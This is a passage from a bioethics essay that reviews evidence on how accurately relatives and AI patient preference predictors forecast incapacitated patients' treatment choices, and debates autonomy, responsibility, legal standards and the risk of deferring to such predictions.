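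Relatives may also need other kinds of help more than they need help knowing what the patient would have chosen. *Families' Experiences of Surrogate Decision-Making and Challenges of Shared Decision-Making* reports a survey of 60 relatives who had decided for a patient, 41 of whom described support they had hoped for from staff. Twenty-two of them had hoped for a prognosis, eight for help with how to make a decision, and six for help in bringing the family's wishes together. None of the listed answers was specifically about what the patient would have chosen, although some of those who wanted help with deciding may have had that in mind.

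The evidence that predictors would harm relatives is no better. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues offer a plausible but hypothetical story about Ms. P's children, and Earp and colleagues accept that the effect on surrogates' stress still needs testing. Researchers could randomly assign relatives to receive a prediction or not, then ask them some months later about guilt, regret and family quarrels.

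They would need to report separately on the relatives whom the prediction contradicted. Suppose the tool agrees with 70% of relatives and lowers their guilt by one point on a ten-point scale, but contradicts the other 30% and raises their guilt by two points. Average guilt would fall by 0.1 points, so the tool would appear to make almost no difference.

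## How accurately models and relatives predict choices

The accuracy of a preference model and of a patient's children affects how often they would disagree and how often the model would be right when they did. Researchers measure accuracy by asking people what they would choose in hypothetical scenarios, then counting how often a relative's or a model's predictions match their answers.

### Relatives' guesses

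In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks recovery unlikely. A relative has to predict whether she would want the staff to try to revive her if her heart stopped. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, is the usual source for how well relatives answer questions like this. It combined 16 studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right 50% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse than either.

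Later research has found much the same. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed studies of how well relatives predict choices about dementia and similar conditions. The median accuracy was 71%, and half of the results fell between 64% and 75%. The lowest and highest results came from one study of 14 pairs, in which 33% of the relatives who heard a description of advanced dementia predicted the patient's answer correctly, compared with 100% of those who watched a video of someone with the disease. That study is too small to rely on, but it suggests that some relatives predict wrongly because they misunderstand the illness, even if they understand the patient.

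The evidence conflicts on whether talking about treatment beforehand helps surrogates predict a patient's choices. The 2006 review found that it made no difference, and *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which such conversations only made surrogates less likely to say that they didn't know. But Clayton and colleagues list a study of 300 pairs, led by Daniel Sulmasy, in which surrogates had 1.9 times the odds of being right if the patient had spoken to them in detail about end-of-life care. The level of detail may explain the different results. In the same study, surrogates who had experience of life-sustaining treatment had less than half the odds of being right compared with other surrogates. Perhaps the experience had changed what they wanted for themselves, and they assumed that the patient would agree.

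Other research also suggests that relatives' own attitudes make their predictions less accurate. The older couples in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed that they should respect each other's wishes, but they couldn't entirely put their own aside. Some of their errors may have come from different attitudes to risk. A man may know that his wife dreads being dependent and still misjudge how small a chance of recovery she would risk it for.

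Relatives see a person's gestures and looks and share her life, yet they still get about a third of the answers wrong. This is a problem for critics who expect models to fail because they lack these things, and Earp and colleagues make it one of their main replies. It does show that knowing someone closely is not enough to predict her choices reliably.

Close knowledge could still be useful despite this result. Relatives might have scored 60% without it. They might also have understood the patient well but let their own preferences distort their predictions. In the studies, relatives predict the answers a patient gives on a questionnaire while she can still think and talk. This doesn't measure whether a daughter could tell from her mother's face that she had had enough, because the scenarios don't include facial expressions.

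### Spotting the people who differ

A score of 68% or even 96% is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients gave the same answer. For example, in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered choices such as whether to accept a drug that dissolves blood clots. Surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly 76.5% of the time overall. The last three columns below are calculated from the study's counts for three of its four scenarios.

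| Choice | Relatives' accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the majority's answer | Patients who differed from the majority | Number of these whom relatives identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 5 | 1 |
| An operation to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% | 19 | 2 |
| A clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% | 43 | 9 |

Someone who had never met the patients but knew what most people choose would have predicted their choices more accurately than their relatives did in every scenario. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In the first scenario, 97.5% of patients and the same share of relatives chose the drug, so they would have agreed 95.1% of the time by chance. They actually agreed 96% of the time, which is 18% of the way from 95.1% to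 100%, so kappa was 0.18. In the fourth scenario, which offered a different kind of trial, they agreed about half the time and kappa was slightly below zero.

Still, in the first three scenarios the relatives had some sense, though a weak one, of which patients would give the minority's answer. They predicted that answer for 21% of the patients who wanted the trial and for only 11% of those who didn't, and the other two rows show the same tendency.

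The crude population rule of 2007 raises the same issue. Shalowitz and colleagues tested it on scenarios from earlier studies and found that it predicted 78.5% of patients' choices, while surrogates predicted 78.4%. (Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.) Equal averages can come from very different errors, so these results don't show that knowing the patient adds nothing to knowing the prognosis. Suppose 80 of 100 patients want what most people want. The rule gets all 80 right and the other 20 wrong. Relatives who recognise ten of the 20 unusual patients, but mistake ten ordinary patients for unusual ones, also get 80 right, but unlike the rule, they can predict an unusual patient's choice correctly.

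### What the models have achieved

A team that included Starke and Jox, who had doubted the P4, ran the first working test of a learned predictor. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey of older people. The team trained three models to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used data that hospital records would probably contain, and the third used richer information about the person's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, averaged over five rounds in which the team trained the model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest.

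All three models predicted the participants' answers better than the participants' partners did. Because the models and partners predicted the same answers, this comparison is fairer than one between a model's score and the 68% from other studies, which used other scenarios. But even the demographic model beat the partners, so a model didn't need intimate knowledge of a person to do better. The result also covers only one question, whether the person would want resuscitation. A yes doesn't show how long they would accept a ventilator afterwards, which is what the family of the woman with the head injury has to decide.

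Language models have scored higher, but on tests that are harder to interpret. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) invited 15 people in Singapore to train an agent to speak for them. All were over 40 and had some experience of serious illness, their own or that of someone close to them. They told the agent their preferences, then considered resuscitation in five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with the family in disagreement. They agreed with the agent on 86.7% of the decisions, which would be 65 out of 75 if everyone completed all five.

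The agent had just heard what the participants wanted, which made its task easier than inferring their wishes from old emails. Some scenarios were probably easy too, since most people want resuscitation when they are likely to recover. No relatives made predictions for comparison. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the project page of a team at the National University of Singapore, cites the 86.7% for an early prototype that the team is now extending. The page describes a "patient co-pilot" that helps people apply their values to a treatment decision and points out tensions between them. That would be useful to a patient who can still respond, but the 86.7% doesn't establish how well the tool would predict an incapacitated patient's choice.

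Two studies tested how much a language model learns from a person's earlier choices. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on patients' choices between pairs of cancer treatments that differed in survival, limits on health and cost. After seeing five of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted others correctly 53% of the time, barely better than chance. With ten it reached 64%, and with 28 about 70%. It did better when the two treatments differed more obviously. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* tested GPT-4 on choices between donor kidneys. It was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80% after seeing five. One choice between two kidneys reveals little about a person, so most of that accuracy can't have come from learning about the individual in detail.

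In both studies, Cheng and colleagues generated synthetic patients from the answers of real patients. In the kidney study they used a version of the logistic model, so each synthetic patient had a fixed weight for every feature of a kidney, plus some randomness. None of them could therefore find two options incomparable or have a change of heart. A high score shows that GPT-4 can recover preferences that already have the form of a utility function, but it isn't evidence about values that don't.

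Results with real people were less encouraging. *Who Gets the Kidney?* gave language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, but this improved their predictions of that person's other decisions little or not at all. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time when people had to choose one of the patients, and 76% when they could also be undecided. So the decisions contained information about the person that the language models failed to use. Fine-tuning might work better than examples in a prompt, but a model's fluency doesn't show that it has learned what its user wants.

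### Agreement with oneself

People don't always give the same answer twice, which limits how accurately any model can predict their answers. Park and colleagues accounted for this when they tested models built from interviews with 1,052 people. The models matched about 69% of people's survey answers, while people matched about 81% of their own answers when asked again two weeks later. The study's widely quoted figure of 85% is 69 divided by 81, which is the models' accuracy relative to people's own consistency.

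Both sides have described the result more generously. Earp and colleagues put the accuracy at about 85%, and Marchegiani (2026), a critic of the P4, writes in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the models inferred preferences correctly 84% of the time. She also points out that the models were given the interview as input when they answered, whereas a P4 would be fine-tuned on years of messages, which she expects to make it less accurate. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same patients.

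Dividing a model's accuracy by people's consistency is reasonable when people are careless, because no model could predict their slips. But it would also hide real changes of mind. If a patient answers differently the second time because her outlook has changed, the model's failure to predict this looks like her inconsistency and lowers the final score only slightly.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) gives an idea of how much modelling individuals helps. The researchers had people judge kidney cases in several sessions and fitted a separate model to each session. Depending on the type of model, two models of the same person agreed on an average of 81% to 85% of new cases, compared with 75% to 80% for models of different people. Learning from the right person's answers therefore raised agreement by only about five percentage points on average. But some pairs of people agreed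 on barely half of the cases, and for them it would matter a great deal whose answers a model had learned from.

### An average can hide the patients in dispute

Bishop could accept every figure so far. He claimed only that revelation or love can lead someone to a decision that her record wouldn't predict, not that most people's choices are hard to predict. Suppose that 90 of 100 patients still want what they always wanted, and a model predicts 80% of their choices correctly. The other ten have been transformed by an experience, and the model is right about only 30% of them. It is right about 72 patients in the first group and three in the second, or 75% overall. Relatives score about 68%, so a hospital might well buy the model.

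Overall accuracy could improve while predictions for the ten transformed patients got worse. If a new version were right about 84% of the unchanged patients and none of the transformed ones, it would score 75.6% overall and appear to be an improvement.

These numbers are invented, and no study has established the real ones. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test outside medicine, gives a hint. It measures how well AI agents carry out phone tasks for a particular user. Claude Opus 5, the best agent tested, completed 91.6% of the required actions, but only 69.4% of its decisions that depended on the user were right. When the user's preferences conflicted with their history, agents did worse on these decisions but carried out the actions about as well as usual. They were also poor at recognising when they needed to ask. Unlike a phone's owner, an unconscious patient can't correct such mistakes.

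Relatives, like models, might be right about 80% of patients whose values have not changed and 30% of those whose values have, particularly if the change came suddenly and the patient told only a nurse. The example is a reason to report accuracy separately for the two groups, whether a model or a relative makes the prediction.

### Predictions that nobody can check

Some critics doubt that tests like these could ever justify using a P4. Biller-Andorno and colleagues object that there is no agreed procedure for evaluating such models. A deeper problem is that an unconscious patient can't confirm a prediction, and nobody ever will if her doctors withdraw treatment and she dies.

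Earp and colleagues reply that this is equally true of a relative's prediction. Judging by the patient's best interests instead wouldn't remove the uncertainty about what she wanted. They propose comparing all the available methods on the same hypothetical cases and using the best. Where possible, researchers could also study people close to losing capacity. They would make predictions from older records, compare these with what the patients said shortly before losing capacity, and put the same questions to any who recovered.

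The reply is right that critics can't fault only models for the lack of proof. But a comparison on hypothetical cases could still lead us to choose the wrong method. A model might predict better than relatives among healthy volunteers but worse among patients whose last month changed them, because the relatives were there during that month. The studies of people close to losing capacity would therefore be much more informative than another survey of healthy people, though much harder to do.

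Rzepiński and colleagues object that even a well-tested P4 would lack certainty. They contrast it with gene therapy, which relies on knowledge of how molecules cause disease. A P4's predictions rest on analogy with what the patient did before or what similar people did, and no such inference is logically valid. They argue that a decision about someone's life should be certain to agree with her preferences, and that a satisfactory average rate of agreement isn't enough.

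Earp and colleagues answer that doctors often use treatments they know are effective without fully knowing why they work. They add that no surrogate could meet the demand for certainty, and perhaps no patient could either. This seems to be a decisive objection to requiring certainty. Such a requirement would rule out asking the husband, and arguably even following an advance directive, since its writer may have changed her mind.

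A weaker form of the objection still holds, because a family needs to know how uncertain a prediction is in their own case. Suppose two models are each right about 70% of patients. One gives a confidence of 70% for every patient, while the other gives 90% for half of them and 50% for the rest, which also shows which families should look for more evidence. In the kidney study, GPT-4's stated confidence averaged around 79 out of 100 when its accuracy was 80%, but that average doesn't show whether its confidence was higher for the patients it got right. The direction of the errors also matters, but a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish predicting that a patient would refuse treatment she wanted from predicting that she would accept treatment she didn't want.

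Earp and colleagues concede that nobody knows how accurate a P4 would have to be to justify building one, and they ask critics to compare it with current practice. A patient with no relatives may now get no prediction at all. Even patients who have said what they want can't rely on getting it. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a multicentre study in which patients' stated preferences for end-of-life care agreed with the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the 68% for relatives, because it measures whether hospitals recorded known wishes, not whether anyone could guess unknown ones. But it suggests that some hospitals could do more for patients by recording their stated wishes than by buying a better predictor.

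Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital had adopted a predictor in the 18 years since the first proposal, so models have not yet been able to improve on this record in practice. They attribute this more to the predictors' design than to their accuracy. They think developers have tried to replace the advance directive with a model that returns a few general preferences regardless of the setting, how quickly doctors have to decide, and who is involved. They want predictors designed for particular situations, such as the first decisions after a severe brain injury.

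### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani argues that a P4 would be of no use even if it were often right. Its designers promised accuracy together with a justification that the P3 lacked, because its predictions would rest on the patient's own values. She thinks it can't deliver both in a way that helps:

1. Either the patient's messages and records contain evidence that bears directly on the decision, or they don't.
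2. If they do, her family and doctors would do better to read the evidence itself, with its date and context. The P4 is unnecessary.
3. If they don't, the P4 fills the gap with patterns from its general training, as a P3 would, but sounds as though it knew her. The P4 is unhelpful and may mislead.

Her main example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that regards withdrawing life support from paralysed people as a sin, and she often said she agreed. Recently she privately told a close friend that she was losing her faith and rethinking this view, but she kept repeating it to her family because she feared their judgement. Marchegiani expects a P4 to predict that Alice would want life support, since hundreds of old messages outweigh a few new ones. Giving extra weight to personal conversations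 wouldn't help, because Alice expressed both views in them.

As an alternative, she proposes a Patient Preference Retriever. It would search Alice's messages for passages relevant to the decision and show them word for word, with dates and links, sorted into those for and against treatment. Her relatives and doctors would then interpret them. If Alice had a change of heart and mentioned it only once in writing, the retriever would show that message, while a fine-tuned model would probably lose it among her other messages. This is an advantage for anyone worried that a model would miss a revelation.

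The dilemma's weak point is its first step, because evidence can be relevant without bearing directly on the decision. For the woman with the head injury, the refused lifts and the remarks about a neighbour's nursing home are evidence of this kind. No single message about them would be worth retrieving, but a model might learn something from the pattern. Marchegiani could answer that nobody has shown a P4 would find the pattern in a patient's own life rather than repeat what is typical of women who write such emails. In earlier research, digital twins did only minimally better than "empty personas", which gives her some support. Researchers could test this by training one model on the patient's writings and another on a similar stranger's, then checking whether the first better predicts the patient's choices.

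The retriever's output also involves interpretation. In Marchegiani's mock-up of that output, the sentence "My faith is a big part of who I am" is listed as evidence that Alice might have wanted treatment. Yet in the survey of dialysis patients, fewer than half of the most religious group wanted ventilation. A relative who reads the sentence in that list therefore also receives an interpretation of it, which may be wrong.

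The retriever would then leave the final judgement to relatives, whose mistakes were the reason for wanting a predictor. Nobody has tested whether relatives predict better after reading the passages. Privacy is a harder problem, because the retriever would help Alice by showing her doubts to the family she hid them from. Marchegiani recognises that quoting messages reveals more than a P4 would, and suggests that an impartial reviewer bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

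### Testing people who have changed

A study could test whether models fail the people Bishop has in mind. It might begin with seriously ill patients who can still make decisions. Researchers would ask them about treatment scenarios and repeat the questions a week later to measure ordinary inconsistency. They would give the model the writings and records of patients who agreed, then add no more data. Over the next year or two, an interviewer would regularly ask the patients whether anything had changed what mattered to them. Patients who reported such a change would answer the scenarios again, and the model and a close relative would each predict the new answers.

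The researchers would have to decide who counts as transformed without looking at the treatment answers. If they picked only patients whose answers had flipped, the model would fail however sensible its method. On a yes-or-no question, a model that was right about 80% of these patients' old answers would be right about only 20% of their new ones. The group should also include patients who report a conversion but still want the same treatment as before.

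The study would also need to be large. If one patient in ten reported a change of this kind, following 1,000 patients would yield about 100 who did. An accuracy of 30% in a group of 100 has a margin of error of about nine points. In a group of ten, the margin would be about 28 points, too wide to show whether the model did worse than a coin flip.

In a test on religious patients, it would be better to group them by what they believe about the decision, for example that God may work a miracle, that only God should choose the hour of death, or that faith leaves the choice to them. If they were treated as one group, Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse blood very predictably, could raise the average accuracy and hide poor predictions for everyone else. The researchers should also record the relatives' religion. In two of the studies that Clayton and colleagues review, accuracy was higher for people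 who didn't go to church, and in the larger study those people were the surrogates. Perhaps churchgoing surrogates attributed their own beliefs to the patient.

*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) argues that equal error rates are not enough to make a surrogate fair, because it should also faithfully express the patient's worldview. A model could correctly predict the choices of 75% of Catholics and 75% of atheists, yet base its prediction that a Catholic will refuse treatment on reasons she would reject. To check for this, researchers could show participants the model's reasons mixed with reasons written for somebody else, and ask which they recognise as their own.

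The same study could measure how much sharing a life with a patient improves predictions of her choices. A stranger would predict them after reading her letters, her daughter without reading them, and a second relative after reading them. If daughters did better than strangers only for patients who had changed, the difference in average accuracy across all patients would be very small, but the daughters would have seen something that the letters left out.

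## Whether the decision should stay with people

Suppose a study like this succeeded completely, and engineers built a predictor that was right about every patient, including those who had changed. A man with full capacity is asleep in hospital with a badly infected foot. The predictor shows that he would agree to an amputation, and his surgeons have every reason to trust it. They still have to wake him and ask. Operating while he slept would wrong him, even if he would have chosen the surgery, because the choice was his. So knowing what a person would choose doesn't by itself give anyone permission to act on it.

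Suppose a woman on a ventilator can't be woken, so someone has to act without her answer. A perfect predictor shows that she would choose comfort care, but her husband wants to wait until their son gets home. The prediction doesn't establish whether he may delay, or whether the hospital may overrule him. She may also have preferred to leave such decisions to her family and doctor, as most of the older inpatients surveyed by Puchalski and colleagues did. A perfect predictor would show that too, and following it would mean letting her husband and doctor decide.

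### Whether following a prediction respects autonomy

Annoni, another critic of the P4, argues that substituted judgement isn't about autonomy. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues restate and answer his case in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (2025). In Annoni's view, respecting someone's autonomy requires her explicit, actual and specific consent, which an unconscious patient can't give. If acting on her presumed values were enough, it should also be enough for a patient who is awake. A doctor could then secretly give a competent patient a placebo if he reasonably believed she would prefer it. Most people would say this violates her autonomy.

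Earp and colleagues reply that a competent patient's current choice takes priority, and that deceiving her undermines it. An unconscious patient has no current choice, so her doctors should look first to her advance directive and then to her values. They argue that respect for autonomy comes in degrees, and that acting on her values respects it more than acting on other people's ideas of what is good for her. They add that Annoni's standard would also rule out advance directives, broad consent to the use of samples in research, emergency treatment of unconscious patients, and repeat prescriptions.

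The first part of this reply works. The placebo case, like the infected foot case, shows that a prediction can't replace a choice the patient is able to make, but it doesn't show that a prediction is worthless when she can't make one. The list of examples is weaker, because people who write a directive or donate samples have agreed to something, and doctors can justify emergency treatment by the patient's need. Annoni could accept all of these practices and still deny that a prediction from old emails amounts to consent.

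Both sides think the P4 could be useful. Annoni suggests it might help relatives honour the patient's unique identity, and Earp and colleagues accept this as a further purpose. But the disagreement affects how much authority a prediction has. A relative needs a very good reason to go against the prediction if following it means obeying the patient, but can weigh it against other things, such as her comfort now, if following it only honours who she was. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) would use predictions to improve best-interests decisions, where preferences are one consideration among several.

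### Grasping the patient's reasons

Legal philosophers have long puzzled over "naked" statistical evidence. Suppose 1,000 people watched a football match and only 100 of them paid. A spectator picked at random probably didn't pay, but few people would want a court to fine him on that basis, because none of the evidence is about him specifically. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, objects to the P3 on similar grounds. He thinks a criminal sentence should depend on what disposes this offender to reoffend, not on how often people of the same race do, and that a decision about resuscitation should likewise depend on what disposes this patient to want it.

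One weakness in the comparison with courts is that a hospital has no safe default. A court that lacks evidence about the spectator can let him go, and we accept that some guilty people will escape. But keeping a patient on a ventilator against her wishes and letting her die against her wishes are both serious wrongs. If 90% of people like her would refuse the ventilator, ignoring that figure doesn't make the decision any more specific to her.

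The P4 is meant to avoid the problem by using the patient's own words, and Sharadin assumes for the sake of argument that it does. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, think it would still fall short. The parrots are language models, which critics say repeat patterns of words without regard to their meaning. Starke and Jox argue that respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding and applying her personal reasoning, which takes a rich knowledge of her life and relationships. Matching her preference is not enough, because a decision could do that by chance. They also hold that only another autonomous agent can fully respect a person's autonomy. And language models sometimes change their answers when a question is rephrased. We would stop relying on a relative who was for or against treatment depending on how the doctor phrased the question.

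Earp and colleagues distinguish two senses of "understand". In one sense, some theorists think, a computer can understand reasoning without being conscious. In the other, understanding requires a conscious grasp of how things fit together, which language models probably lack. Earp and colleagues doubt that the P4 needs either kind of understanding, because its job is only to supply information. They add that relatives who so often predict the patient's wishes wrongly can't usually be grasping the patient's reasons either.

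The objection about chance doesn't seem to apply to an accurate model. A P4 that was right about most patients because of what they had written would not be lucky in the way a doctor would be who picked the right treatment by tossing a coin. The claim that only an autonomous agent can show respect is harder to dismiss, but it counts against letting the P4 decide, not against consulting it. A husband who reads the prediction, checks it against his wife's letters and then makes up his own mind is an autonomous agent trying to understand her reasons.

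### Imagining pain and fear

A daughter can imagine lying awake with a tube in her throat, unable to call out, but a program presumably can't, and some people think this alone disqualifies it. Refolo and colleagues reviewed 16 publications on AI-based predictors and found concerns in several of them that the predictors would make decisions less human and weaken the empathy that care depends on.

Imagination, though, has a poor record of predicting choices. Healthy people tend to underestimate the quality of life with a disability, so a daughter who pictures herself paralysed may learn only how frightened she would be. A predictor might be no more accurate. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues give the example of someone whose posts consistently suggest that he would rather be dead than live with a spinal cord injury, and they expect a successful algorithm to reproduce his misjudgement.

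Empathy also does things unrelated to prediction. A nurse who winces as she clears a patient's airway may ask the doctor for more pain relief, whatever the patient's views on ventilators. A daughter who can imagine her father's fear has a reason to stay with him that night. Hospitals therefore need empathy even if, as a defender of the P4 can argue, it doesn't make relatives' predictions accurate.

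### Somebody to answer for the decision

Nobody can check a prediction about a patient who has died, whereas a later operation may reveal that software misread a scan. Starke and Jox argue that whoever decides must therefore bear the moral responsibility and live with it, which a P4 can't do. They fear that distressed relatives and doctors would be tempted to pass the burden on, because "decision making is so much easier if a machine does it for you".

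Earp and colleagues want hospital policies under which relatives and the medical team remain responsible for treatment decisions, but that responsibility could become a formality. If a daughter could agree with the prediction by ticking a box but had to write a page to disagree, she might be held responsible for a decision she had hardly made.

A better reply is that people can be responsible for a decision without making it unaided. A judge who relies on a fingerprint expert still answers for her verdict, and she can explain why she trusted the expert. A doctor who relied on a P4 should be able to do the same, so he would need to know what evidence about the patient its prediction was based on and how accurate it had been for similar patients. Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) surveyed 400 German doctors for *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated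 patients*, and more than 70% fully agreed that they would want to be able to retrace the program's steps. Current language models don't fully allow this, which is a reason to give their predictions less weight than their accuracy alone would suggest.

### Deciding together

One doctor in that survey said case meetings let staff and relatives step back from the pressures of time and money and ask whether what they are doing is good and whether the patient even wants it. On this view, the conversation has value whatever its result. Two sisters who have talked through their mother's last illness may understand each other better, even if a program would have predicted the same decision.

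But the patient suffers if the conversation ends in the wrong treatment. The sisters could also have a good talk about a prediction, and if one of them always gets her way, their talk might be worse without it. So the sisters have reason to meet, since deciding together has value, but that value is a poor reason to withhold information from them.

The meeting can also improve the decision. According to Earp and colleagues, two other critics, Cordeiro and Kirjanenko, fear that relying on a P4 while leaving out people close to the patient would make doctors more paternalistic. They want the conversation to include relatives as well as friends and support workers, who may know things that neither the family nor the patient's emails reveal.

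### When the prediction should win

In a 2020 article subtitled "Why AI Trumps Family", Hubbard and Greenblum argued for giving the algorithm more power. As Funer and Hempeler summarise the proposal, if an algorithm performed well and the patient had no legally authorised surrogate, the algorithm should have the authority to decide, not family members. This is narrower than the subtitle suggests, since a daughter whom the patient had legally appointed would presumably keep her role.

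The natural argument for letting a preference model overrule a less accurate relative is that otherwise more patients would get treatment they would have refused, or go without treatment they wanted.

Relatives may have authority for reasons other than accuracy. But even if accuracy were all that mattered, a better average would give less reason to overrule a relative than it seems to. Suppose a program is right about 80% of patients and relatives about 70%, that there are two options, and that their errors are unrelated. For 100 patients:

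- both are right about 56;
- both are wrong about 6;
- only the program is right about 24;
- only the relative is right about 14.

The relative and the program disagree about 38 patients, and the program is right about 24 of them, or 63%. Always following the program would therefore give the wrong answer in more than a third of these disputes. When the two agree, they are right about 56 of 62 patients, or 90%. So a relative's view is worth having even if she is less accurate, and a hospital that replaced her with the program would lose a check on its predictions.

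The case for relying on a program is strongest when the patient has nobody. A man might collapse at a bus station, have no visitors, and never have written a directive. Without a prediction, strangers would decide what is best for him. Earp and colleagues find it hard to see a better way to approximate such a patient's former preferences than something like a P4.

The same patient is also the least protected from the program's mistakes. Nobody can correct the facts that staff enter about him, or point out that the emails on his phone were mostly written for a former employer. The program may have little to learn from, so it might fall back on what is typical of men his age. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that using such tools for vulnerable patients raises questions of fair procedure, which they would address through institutional safeguards rather than by denying these patients the tool.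 One obvious safeguard is to appoint an independent person to speak for him and challenge the prediction.

### What the law allows

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 already requires a hospital, in most cases, to bring in an independent advocate before giving serious medical treatment to a patient who lacks capacity and has nobody suitable to consult. Relatives have less power under the Act than many of them expect. Unless the patient or a court has appointed a relative to decide, the treating doctor usually decides, based on the patient's best interests. The doctor must consider the patient's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and consult the people close to the patient. If they can't agree, a court can decide.

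In Germany, if no advance directive fits the situation, the patient's representative has to work out his presumed will from concrete evidence, such as his earlier remarks and his ethical or religious convictions. Since 2023, a spouse has been able to represent an incapacitated patient in health matters for up to six months, but an adult child still needs the patient's authorisation or a court appointment.

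In the United States, the rules vary by state, though most use a fixed order of relatives. In *Cruzan* (1990), the Supreme Court let Missouri require clear and convincing evidence of a patient's own wishes before her family could have her feeding tube removed.

All three systems give the decision to a person or a court, so a prediction could only be evidence. A P3's prediction from a man's age and religion would probably not count as a concrete indication of his will in Germany, or as clear and convincing evidence in Missouri. The letters a P4 learned from might meet those standards, which is another reason for the family to see the letters themselves. An English doctor could take either kind of prediction into account. All three systems would need new legislation to give an algorithm the authority to decide.

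### What patients and doctors want

*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* surveyed 21 people who advise hospitals on behalf of patients and families. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they mostly agreed that AI has a role in healthcare (4.29) but firmly rejected letting it make treatment decisions on its own (1.38). The group was small, highly educated and almost entirely white, and the questions were about medical AI in general.

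Benzinger and colleagues asked 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists to read about a program that uses medical records to predict what incapacitated patients would want. Of these 400 doctors, 394 wrote about its benefits or risks.

| Benefit or risk | Doctors who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Dehumanised decisions | 146 |
| Faster decisions | 122 |
| More objective decisions | 88 |
| Relying on the program too much | 55 |
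| Wrong predictions | 46 |

Only three doctors saw no risks, and 21 saw no benefits. The doctors were more positive about human ethics advisers, although only 59% of those with access to such a service had ever used it.

The word "dehumanised" covered several complaints. One doctor objected that a decision based on demographic data isn't individual. That is a good criticism of a P3, which the program in the survey resembled, but it may not apply to a P4. Another pointed out that patients have a right to be irrational, which an objective program might ignore. The doctors joined through an online panel, so they may have been more comfortable with technology than most of their colleagues.

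Patients and surrogates seem more supportive of preference predictors. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of the 26 surrogates favoured them. Refolo and colleagues report a 2016 survey of 1,169 patients, in which 78.9% supported using a predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% were opposed. But if the predictor and their surrogate disagreed about what they would want, these patients preferred the surrogate's prediction, according to Benzinger and colleagues. None of these surveys sampled the general public, and all the respondents were judging a tool they had never used.

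### The pull of a number

Most of these people want a prediction as advice. Starke and Jox doubt that it would remain advice for long. They think that if a P4 proved more accurate than relatives, it is unrealistic to expect that relatives would be able, or allowed, to disregard it, so its prediction would in practice determine the decision.

An anonymous reviewer of the 2026 reply to critics raised a similar worry, which Earp and colleagues print in a footnote. Relatives might feel obliged to use even an optional P4, particularly if staff became upset when a family seemed to depart from the patient's wishes. Once hospitals had adopted it widely, its influence would be hard to measure. Earp and colleagues accept the risk and propose starting with small, controlled studies that record whether people feel pressure to defer.

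Asking people whether they felt pressure is sensible but can miss deference they don't notice. Researchers could instead test whether people follow a prediction more often when it is right. Volunteers would predict the choices of someone they knew well, then see the program's predictions and could change their answers. If they switched to the program's answer in 60% of disagreements whether or not it was right, they would be following it blindly. They would be using what they knew about the person if they switched 70% of the time when the program was right but only 20% when it was wrong.

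Hospitals could also ask relatives to write down their own view before seeing the prediction. Agreement between the two would then remain informative, as it was in the example of 100 patients. If a daughter sees the prediction first and always adopts it, her agreement adds no information, and the shared answer is right 80% of the time rather than 90%.

### Four arrangements and a recent convert

How much this matters depends on how a hospital uses the prediction. Suppose a 68-year-old retired bus driver, an outspoken atheist, wrote in dozens of emails that machines should never keep him alive. A month before a severe stroke, he joined a church and told its pastor that only God should end a life. He would now want to stay on a ventilator, but a P4 trained on his emails gives an 85% probability that he would refuse.

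| Arrangement | If nobody at the hospital knows about the conversion | If his daughter and the pastor report it |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction is one piece of evidence | The 85% confirms what his daughter remembers, and the doctors stop ventilation | The family and doctors weigh the pastor's account against the 85% |
| The program gives no prediction if it is unsure or the patient's life has recently changed | It still gives 85%, because it isn't unsure | It gives no figure, and the family looks for recent evidence |
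| Two years ago, he corrected and signed a forecast of his wishes | The doctors follow his signed refusal | The doctors have to ask whether the refusal still stands |
| People decide without a prediction | His daughter relies on his old opinions, and the doctors stop ventilation | The family and doctors rely on the pastor's account and their own memories |

The conversion goes unnoticed under all four arrangements if nobody reports it. The arrangements differ in how easily people can act on it once they know.

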